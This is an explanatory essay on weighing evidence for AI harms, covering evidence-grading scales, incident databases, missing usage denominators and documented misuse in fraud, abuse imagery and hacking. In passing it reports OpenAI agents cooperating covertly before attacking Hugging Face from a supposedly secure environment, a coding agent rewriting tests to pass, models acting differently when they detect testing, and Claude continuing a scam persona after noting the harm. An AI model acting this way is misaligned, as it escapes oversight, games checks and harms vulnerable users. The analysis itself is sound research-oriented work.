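# How certain are future AI harms? Judging projected harms against observed ones

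## What counts as an observed, a projected or a certain harm

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, and part of the disagreement concerns evidence. Some harms from AI have happened and have identifiable victims. Researchers have produced others only in experiments. Others are only predictions, ranging from modest harms to human extinction. A standard of proof that suits one kind of harm can be useless for another.

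One claim about AI harm is that criminals use AI for fraud. Another is that AI models deceive people in tests. A third is that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task) will kill everyone.

The fraud claim is the easiest to establish, since a few well-investigated cases are enough to show that such fraud happens. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. There is therefore firm evidence that criminals use AI for fraud, but not yet that such fraud is widespread.

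The evidence for the claim about deception is a record of what the researchers told the model, what the model did, and whether another team got the same result. This record shows what happened in the test, but concluding that models deceive their users also requires evidence that the test resembles ordinary use.

Nobody can point to a case that supports the extinction claim, but the lack of one does not refute it, since nobody would be left to report an extinction. Its supporters have to rely on arguments about how such systems would behave, tests of present systems, and forecasts. Saying that extinction "will" happen asserts a probability close to 100%, and an argument that it could happen falls well short of showing that.

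### Observed harms, test findings and projected harms

An *observed harm* is damage to real people, property or systems that someone has documented and traced to an AI system. A *test finding* is behaviour that researchers have seen only in an experiment or evaluation, with no effect outside it. A *projected harm* is damage that has not happened but that someone predicts from evidence, theory or judgement.

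The awkward case is a test whose effects reach real systems. What decides it here is where the damage fell, whatever the people running the test had in mind. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents working from what Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, call a supposedly secure internal environment, is therefore an observed harm. (An action that reaches an outside system and damages nothing fits neither definition. "Near miss" is the better name for it.)

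A projected harm can be very likely, and few people would doubt the projection that criminals will still use AI for fraud next year. Observing a harm shows that it has happened, but not how common it is. *Prevalence*, how common a harm is, is the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. The second number is the *denominator*, and a count of cases without one doesn't give a rate.

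One solid case is enough to show that a harm can occur, but no number of passed tests can show that it cannot. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the range of possible inputs to a capable system is effectively unbounded, so no test programme can cover them all. Navaie wants safety claims to meet a stricter standard of evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. The model is aviation, where the design target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie does not think anyone can set a comparable number for AI, which lacks the accident statistics and stable conditions behind the aviation figure.

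A lack of proof that AI is safe does not prove that it is dangerous. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He did not say how likely such harm is, so his statement is not a forecast.

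### Misuse, misalignment and incentives

Harms also differ in their source. *Misuse* is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, a swindler might have a chatbot write hundreds of scam messages. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing something its developers and users did not intend or want. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead.

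*Incentive-driven harm* is unintended harm that arises because developers or deployers gain from the behaviour that causes it, or from neglecting safety. Suppose a company tunes a companion app for longer conversations because these bring in more revenue, and some users withdraw from their friends as a result. The app works as designed, but nobody at the company intended to isolate its users. Competition can cause the same kind of harm through what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut precautions step by step to gain an advantage.

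These definitions are narrower than some others. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. By that definition, the companion app might count as misaligned with society. Here it counts as incentive-driven, because the remedy is to change the company's motives. Plain error is also separate from misalignment, since a model that gets a date wrong has malfunctioned but was not necessarily pursuing anything unwanted.

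One event can have several causes. If a company rushes out a model with weak safeguards and a criminal uses it to write malicious software, the harm is misuse, but the company's incentive to rush made that misuse easier.

### Likelihood and confidence

"Certain" has two meanings that people easily confuse. It can mean that an outcome has a probability close to 100%, or that the evidence for a statement is so good that hardly anyone disputes it. A tossed coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads, but confidence in that figure is very high because the mechanism is simple and long experience supports it. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a coup in a country they know nothing about is stating the same probability without any evidence.

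The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has separate vocabularies for the two. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define *likelihood* as a probability and *confidence* as a verbal judgement, from "very low" to "very high", of whether a finding is valid. Confidence rests on the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and on how far experts agree. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. The result is a grid of nine cells, in which confidence rises towards the corner where robust evidence meets high agreement. A finding's place in the grid also affects what authors should report about it:

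| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Only the two ratings themselves | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

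Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. AI research may be weak in this respect. In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it. The statistical range for the share of papers citing such a check extends to about 28%, but even that would leave independent checking uncommon.

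For likelihood, Mastrandrea and colleagues fix the meaning of seven phrases:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The table comes with several rules that matter more for AI than the numbers do. Authors should attach a probability to an outcome only when their confidence is high or very high. Someone who calls a catastrophe "virtually certain" in the IPCC's sense therefore claims both that its probability is at least 99% and that the evidence is strong enough to support that figure. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When one finding depends on another, they should rate each separately, because an effect may be almost certain to follow from a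 cause that is itself in doubt. Many arguments about AI take this form, claiming that disaster will follow if someone builds a certain kind of system. A high rating for that claim does not make it likely that someone will build the system.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it. They recommend that each member write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. Experts also tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from misunderstanding how a system works. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for information on the extremes of the range as well, because an unlikely event can matter greatly if it is large or irreversible.

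Risk analysts have a related idea, "strength of knowledge", which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting alongside the results of an AI risk assessment. It describes how much the assessors know rather than the quality of their work, so a careful team can still have to report that it knows little.

The IPCC's scales have critics even within climate science. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of the panel's special reports, notes complaints that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the boundaries between its scales remain unclear. Applying the scales to AI raises further difficulties. The IPCC needed a common language for large author teams working in an established science, whereas new AI systems come out every few months and experts lack a shared theory of how more capable ones will behave. Experts can therefore accept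 the same test results and still disagree about the future. Low agreement in such cases reflects rival theories more than conflicting data, and new data may be slow to reduce it.

### How medicine grades evidence

Medicine has a stricter system, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations use, including the World Health Organization. Reviewers place the whole body of evidence on an outcome at one of four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*). High certainty means that the true effect very probably lies close to the estimate. Very low certainty means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate, according to the standard wording reproduced in *Pharmacological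 and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Other studies normally start at low, because the people who received the treatment may have differed from the rest to begin with. Reviewers then look for five reasons to rate the evidence down:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in the way researchers designed or ran the studies.
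- **Inconsistency:** results that differ widely for no reason anyone can find.
- **Indirectness:** studies that answer a somewhat different question from the one at hand.
- **Imprecision:** too few participants or events to narrow the answer down.
- **Publication bias:** results that stay unpublished because of what they show. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) treats a body of small, industry-funded studies as suspicious in itself.

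Each reason usually lowers the rating by one level, though a very serious problem can lower it by two. Reviewers can also raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large.

Individual case reports, including those in lists of AI incidents, generally rank as very low-certainty evidence. Schünemann and colleagues give colonoscopy, which occasionally perforates the bowel, as an exception. Spontaneous perforation is so rare that even a limited number of cases, in a large and representative series of patients, can show with high certainty that the procedure causes perforations. Some AI harms are similar. For example, no control group is needed to show what produced a fake video that only an AI system could have made. But a collection of newspaper stories is not a representative series of cases.

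Indirectness is the most important reason to rate down the certainty of evidence from laboratory tests of AI. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, define it as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence in the population, the intervention, the comparison or the outcome. A test of AI deception can be indirect in all four respects. The model may be older than the one people now use. The researchers may have given it instructions that no customer would write. There may be no comparison with ordinary use. And the outcome is usually a surrogate, because the test records a lie in a transcript rather than damage to someone. Guyatt and colleagues worry most about surrogate outcomes.

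Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Drug trials rarely face this complication. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test is less direct evidence of how it behaves in real use, because the test may hide dangerous behaviour or provoke it.

Indirect evidence can still be decisive, as it was during the covid-19 pandemic. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralised it far less well. Nobody had run trials on patients with the new variant. Guyatt and colleagues recount that the guideline panel nevertheless gave the laboratory results more weight than the old trials, which it judged had become very indirect, and issued strong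 recommendations against the drugs. By the same reasoning, a good safety record for last year's AI models is indirect evidence about this year's, and a careful test of the current model may deserve more weight.

GRADE as a whole fits AI badly, however. It was designed to compare options in health care, and it starts from an estimate of an effect. No such estimate exists for a harm that has never happened, and nobody can run a randomised trial of a catastrophe. Nearly everything about projected harms would be rated "very low", so the ratings would no longer separate good arguments from poor ones. Even ordinary AI research gets low ratings. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of 2,289 studies of how AI systems divide work among their components, adapted the five reasons to machine-learning benchmarks and gave a rating of low or very low to every claim that one family of methods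 outperforms another.

Some AI researchers have started to draw up their own categories of evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will change, separates evidence about a model's predictions, the plans based on them, the actions carried out, and operation over time in changing conditions. A flaw in the predictions does not by itself show that anything goes wrong in the plans, actions or later operation. The survey sorts evidence by subject and does not rank the categories by quality.

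### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

The IPCC's grid and GRADE both rate whole bodies of evidence. The useful measure for a single new fact is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the fact if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose it rains on 20% of nights in some town, and you wake to find the street wet. After a rainy night the street is wet 90% of the time. After a dry night it is wet 10% of the time, because of the street-cleaning truck. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, which is 9. To apply it, turn the starting probability into odds and multiply:

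odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of rain were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 9 gives 2.25, a probability of about 69%. Rain has gone from unlikely to likely, but it is still far from certain.

Being 99% sure requires odds of 99 to 1, so starting from odds of 0.25 you would need a combined ratio of 396. Three independent signs as strong as the wet street would be enough, since 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Three wet streets on the truck's route would not be independent, because one truck explains them all. A fact that is equally probable whether or not it rained, such as the street being dark at five in the morning, has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however well it fits the story of a rainy night.

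### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while much of this evidence is missing, which is largely why the *International AI Safety Report* exists. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned it as a shared account of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report recommends no policies. Its second edition covers research published before December 2025, so it leaves out the events of 2026.

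Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may stay exposed to serious damage. The dilemma is worst for risks with little scientific evidence. The evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example, but for risks from systems that do not exist yet, it depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

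According to Xinhua, a United Nations scientific panel reached a similar view in July 2026, warning that clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late to use it. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two bodies are not fully independent.

The following sections rate each kind of harm on the IPCC's evidence-and-agreement grid. The grid accepts theory, experiments and expert judgement as well as field data, and it distinguishes thin evidence from disagreement among experts, which a single scale like GRADE's cannot do. GRADE's concept of indirectness is still useful as a reason to treat a test finding as weaker evidence about real use than about the test itself.

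## How AI incidents are counted, and why counts are not rates

Most public figures on AI harms come from two collections of news reports, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Both show a steep rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. These counts depend on how events get into each collection and how much AI people were using at the time, so the rise alone does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

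### From event to entry

In 2022 a group in Taiwan began setting up dating-app profiles to cheat lonely people out of money, allegedly with the help of voice-cloning software. Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026, and a news agency reported the indictment in English. By mid-November, about four years after the scheme began, the case was on the front page of the AI Incident Database as Incident 1824. The database would probably have no entry for it if the police had not caught the group or if no reporter had mentioned the software.

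Anyone can submit a report to the database, and human editors decide what becomes of it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the rules. A report is a source document, such as an article or a court filing, and an incident is the event it describes, so ten articles about one crash make one incident. Before creating an incident, an editor asks five questions:

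- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. Errors confined to a test are normally excluded too. The database records allegations, and its editors do not investigate the events, so an entry alone does not establish an observed harm.

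The OECD monitor uses software in place of editors. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, or hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them becomes the event's label. Finally, another model compares the new event with the ten most similar ones on file to determine whether they belong together.

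This is fast and works in many languages, but it makes mistakes that an editor would probably catch. The OECD warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a scandal that returns to the news with each court hearing could be counted several times. On 1 December 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a former OpenAI researcher's prediction of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. One of that day's incidents combined real intrusions into Canadian government systems with a test in Britain that breached a simulated network. The same Canadian attack also appears to have had a separate entry.

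The monitor's grand total therefore mixes observed harms with test findings and projected harms. It rose from about 18,935 on 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of 29 a day, or roughly 870 a month. This rate does not show a doubling from the peak of 435, because the 435 excludes hazards. Comparisons over longer periods are also difficult because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries.

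### What the counts leave out

The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. Its counts also depend heavily on what editors choose to research. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes noticing manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, then working backwards through the local press to see what the international news had missed. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. That share, about a tenth, reflects the search of Kosovo's local press rather than the country's share of the world's AI harm, since no editor has searched most countries' local news in this way.

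Counts can also fall when incidents do not. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a limit in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

Recent totals are also incomplete. At least 37 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 are dated 2025, so the figure of 362 for that year was out of date by the summer. Entries are also being added faster. Atherton counted 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, and the highest entry number rose by 210 between the end of July and mid-November, to 1828. Some of these additions reflect new harm and some come from clearing a backlog, but it is impossible to tell from the numbering how many are of each kind.

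The OECD's multilingual feed reduces the language problem, but both collections still depend mainly on someone publishing the story. If a company settles confidentially with an injured customer, journalists may never hear about it. A job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to under-represent harms inside private organisations, harms to marginalised groups, and harms that "unfold as ordinary administration". They add that a lack of entries for a country or industry is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

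Developers could fill some of these gaps. To encourage this, the database's editors began recording official responses to incidents, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 entries, found very few. The companies' own records are much larger. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). Marcus (2026) notes in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The figure shows how much outside counts depend on what developers choose to disclose, but not that the public databases miss tens of thousands of harms.

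Neither headline figure takes account of severity. The Taiwanese fraud allegedly cost more than 20,000 people at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million), and it is one entry. Incident 1825, the next number, is a self-driving bus in Japan that scraped a stone wall without injuring anyone. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe several kinds of harm that are awkward to count at all:

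- **Repeated failures:** a chatbot with millions of users can make the same error thousands of times, and each error might be an incident or all of them together might be one.
- **Harms without clear dates:** in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.
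- **Harms spread across society:** a recommendation system may worsen inequality without doing visible damage to any one person.

An editor can reasonably record the Dutch scandal as one incident or as thousands, and that choice would alter the total by far more than it changes from one year to the next.

### The missing denominator

Even if someone solved all these problems and recorded every AI harm exactly once, the result would still be only a count. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives four explanations for a doubling in reported harms: the systems fail more often, people report failures more often, people have become better at detecting failures, or people use AI twice as much. Each calls for a different policy, and no one can tell from the count alone which explanation is correct.

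The relationship can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Better reporting and better detection both increase the last factor. Only the middle one measures how dangerous a use of AI is.

Recorded incidents rose by 55%, from 233 to 362. If people had used AI a billion times in the first year and two billion times in the second, the rate would have fallen from 233 recorded incidents per billion uses to 181, a drop of 22%. These usage figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. If use had grown by only 20%, the rate would have risen by 29%. The rate fell only if use grew by more than 55%.

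Changes in recording matter just as much:

| Number of uses | Share of harms recorded | Implied change in harms per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Doubled | Down 61% |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% |

The last row is a real possibility because journalists tire of stories that were once novel. A fake celebrity endorsement that made the news in 2023 may not do so now, so the count could understate the trend rather than exaggerate it.

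A rising count of AI incidents is weak evidence that AI is becoming more harmful per use, because growing use would raise the count even if harm per use stayed the same. It is much better evidence that total harm has grown. That also matters, because the harm to a fraud victim is no smaller when most uses of AI are harmless.

Two other figures have some kind of denominator, and neither shows a surge. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China and relied on what companies noticed and were willing to admit. The OECD reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Total AI news is a poor denominator because more articles on other topics, such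 as share prices, would lower the percentage even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

On the IPCC's grid, there is robust evidence and high agreement that recorded incidents are increasing. The evidence on harms per use is limited and doesn't clearly show whether the rate is rising or falling.

The right denominator is often unclear. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), Santoro suggests it might be the number of fakes produced, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do damage. Nobody keeps a register of any of these. In hiring, nearly every large American employer uses software to track applicants, but employers do not have to disclose how many individual decisions AI influences.

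Hospitals keep better records, but they still have to choose what to divide by. If AI played some part in 10,000 hospital stays and 10 of those patients were harmed, the rate is one harm per 1,000 stays. If each stay involved five decisions that a doctor made with AI advice and 300 automatic outputs, the rate is also one harm per 5,000 decisions, or one per 300,000 outputs. All three rates are correct, but a manufacturer would presumably prefer to quote the last because it is the lowest.

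### Self-driving cars, and the question of cause

This kind of measurement works best in transport. The AI Incident Database gives the example of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Crash rates can also be measured for self-driving cars, because companies know how far their vehicles have driven and American regulators require them to report crashes. Santoro calls this the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist.

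*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, used such data to compare the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities. It covered the miles the cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Per mile, the robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. The exact percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and Waymo has since expanded to cities the study did not cover. The comparison group was human drivers in general, including drunk and exhausted ones and people in old cars, so the result does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking.

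Even so, this is far more informative than a list of incidents. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes robotaxis that drove into a flooded road, entered closed construction zones and got in the way of an ambulance. These cases can help engineers find faults, but someone who read only the list would not know that the serious-crash rate compared well with that of human drivers.

A rate still does not show what caused the harm. A robotaxi hit from behind at a red light counts toward the crash rate even though the other driver was at fault. The cause is harder to identify in medicine. Suppose 4% of patients die when doctors use an AI tool and 2% die when they do not. The tool may be causing the extra deaths, or doctors may be using it on their sickest patients. Santoro points out that telling these apart requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care, not just better counting.

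The editors' third question, whether the harm would have happened without the AI, is also about causes, but they have to answer it from published reports. This is sometimes easy, as when a court filing contains citations that a chatbot invented, which would not be there if the chatbot had not been used. It is much harder when an attacker consulted a chatbot before a stabbing, as police allege in cases in the database, because the attacker might have gone ahead anyway.

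### What mandatory reporting adds

Laws that oblige companies to report incidents address a different weakness, the dependence on news. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. In eight of them the reporting regime goes beyond independent databases. For AI, the duties in force in December 2026 are still narrow:

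| Place | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents | Has applied since August 2025 |
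| European Union | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, report serious incidents | Originally due in August 2026; doubtful |

The dates for the two American states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The date in the last row is doubtful because that duty depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone. In April 2026, Santoro still expected the duty to start in August.

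These laws can reveal events that journalists would not hear of, and the reports come from the people who hold the technical records. But the laws cover few of the incidents in the public databases. California's law applies to events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, so it excludes deepfake scams and false legal citations. Reports also go to the authorities rather than directly to the public.

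Mandatory reporting also makes people who fear a fine less willing to volunteer their mistakes. Wei and Heim find that, for this reason, few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account. American aviation addresses the problem with at least eight separate voluntary schemes for different kinds of employee. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the authorities. Nobody can make such an estimate for AI, so both the share of harms recorded and the number of uses remain unknown.

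The California and New York duties concern individual incidents, not how much people use a system, so they will not supply a denominator either. The AI Incident Database is working on one with the research groups MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact. Santoro, who advises the project, says it aims to classify types of incident as rare, spreading quickly or endemic, using estimates of how widely each kind of system is deployed.

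## Misuse: what is documented and how common it is

Police and child-protection bodies count some kinds of AI misuse directly, which gives better evidence than news reports. The evidence is strongest for fraud, then sexual images made without consent, then cyberattacks, all of which have known victims. It is weakest for biological and chemical weapons, where AI misuse has no known victims.

Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI would not show how much harm AI added. A scammer who drafts emails with a chatbot might have written them without it. *Marginal risk* is the harm AI adds beyond what the same people could do with tools they already had, such as search engines, photo editors and ordinary hacking software. Measuring it requires comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't have it. Researchers can arrange that comparison in a laboratory, but not among actual criminals.

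### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the best official source, covering complaints that people and businesses sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses were $20.877 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. The total doesn't measure AI harm, because it includes nearly every crime with an online element, such as failing to deliver goods and stealing card numbers.

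For 2025 the FBI separated out AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses, and most of the money went in investment fraud:

| Crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier to divert a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
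| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and "relative in distress" scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share could be higher, because a victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. The gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud isn't proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, though the FBI treats it as such, because the gap would be the same if most investment swindlers didn't use AI. The share could also be lower, because victims whose complaints mention AI might have lost the money anyway.

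The doubling of annual losses since 2022 also does not show the effect of AI, so extending the trend in total losses would not forecast AI harm. Annual losses grew by $10.6 billion over those three years, and the AI-related losses of 2025 would explain only about 8% of that growth even if all of them were new. Losses also grew faster before chatbots became popular, rising about 57% a year from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, compared with about 27% a year afterward. The pandemic may have inflated the earlier rate, so the slowdown does not rule out that AI increased losses.

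The same data provide a rough test of whether AI makes scams more lucrative. AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, against $20,700 for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which tends to involve large losses, makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Within individual types of crime, AI-related losses per complaint were higher than usual for business email compromise ($224,000 against $123,000) but lower for romance scams ($30,000 against $40,000).

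The most detailed case of AI use within a fraud comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a studio in China that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting, and the apps promised them that everyone was human. There was also roughly one real person for every three AI personas, hired to make video calls that would ease suspicion. Some users told the personas about serious illness, and in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning and then continued in character.

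Anthropic could count the messages because they passed through its own systems, but it gives no figure for the money lost. It also found no new technique in the scheme. AI mostly took over the work of writing the messages. Scams built on long, affectionate conversations with strangers were already an industry, and the FBI describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour to conduct them.

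### Sexual images made without consent

The firmest evidence on children comes from identified victims. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a statistics page from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), reports more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse images identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

The prevalence figures need more care. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from online companies and the public. In NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025), the number of reports linked to generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, a 64-fold increase. Another version of the statistics page, also from NCMEC, then put the whole of 2025 at 1.5 million. It adds that Amazon's AI services submitted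 1.1 million of these and that they "contained no actionable information". Without them, the total is a little over 400,000:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| A link to AI, but no information on how anyone used it | More than 200,000 |
| Users putting an existing abuse file through an AI tool, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt | More than 30,000 |
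| Abuse images that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Treating the 1.5 million as a count of people making such images would overstate the confirmed number by a factor of about 200. The smaller total is also uncertain, because the two versions of the page give different sizes for the unexplained group (200,000 and 133,000).

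NCMEC's *The work never stops* (2026) gives 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. AI-linked reports, excluding Amazon's, were therefore about 2% of the total. NCMEC's staff classed about 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, which is under 0.3% of the files received in 2025 alone. This is probably an undercount, because a realistic fake can be mistaken for a photograph. The companies that sent the files had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated.

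Data on adults are thinner. The lack of systematic figures that Bengio and colleagues noted for fraud extends to intimate images.

AI's contribution is easier to identify here than in fraud. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a naked picture and the offender generated one, then used it for blackmail. This used to require photo-editing skill, which limited who could do it, but NCMEC now finds that the fakes are often made by a child's classmates. Anyone with an ordinary photograph online can become a victim. It is unknown how many of these offenders would have found another way to do harm. Across all extortion complaints to the FBI, the AI-related share was still small in 2025, at 1,764 of 89,129.

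### Cyberattacks

Official figures are nearly useless for measuring AI's part in hacking, because a company whose files are stolen doesn't see the attacker's tools. Someone who receives a call in a cloned voice, by contrast, may later work out what happened. The FBI marked 16 of 3,611 complaints about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) as AI-related, but that count probably reflects what victims could see rather than what attackers used.

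AI developers are better placed to observe misuse because they can read what attackers asked their models to do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026 it had found attackers working this way in every class it investigated, down to lone individuals.

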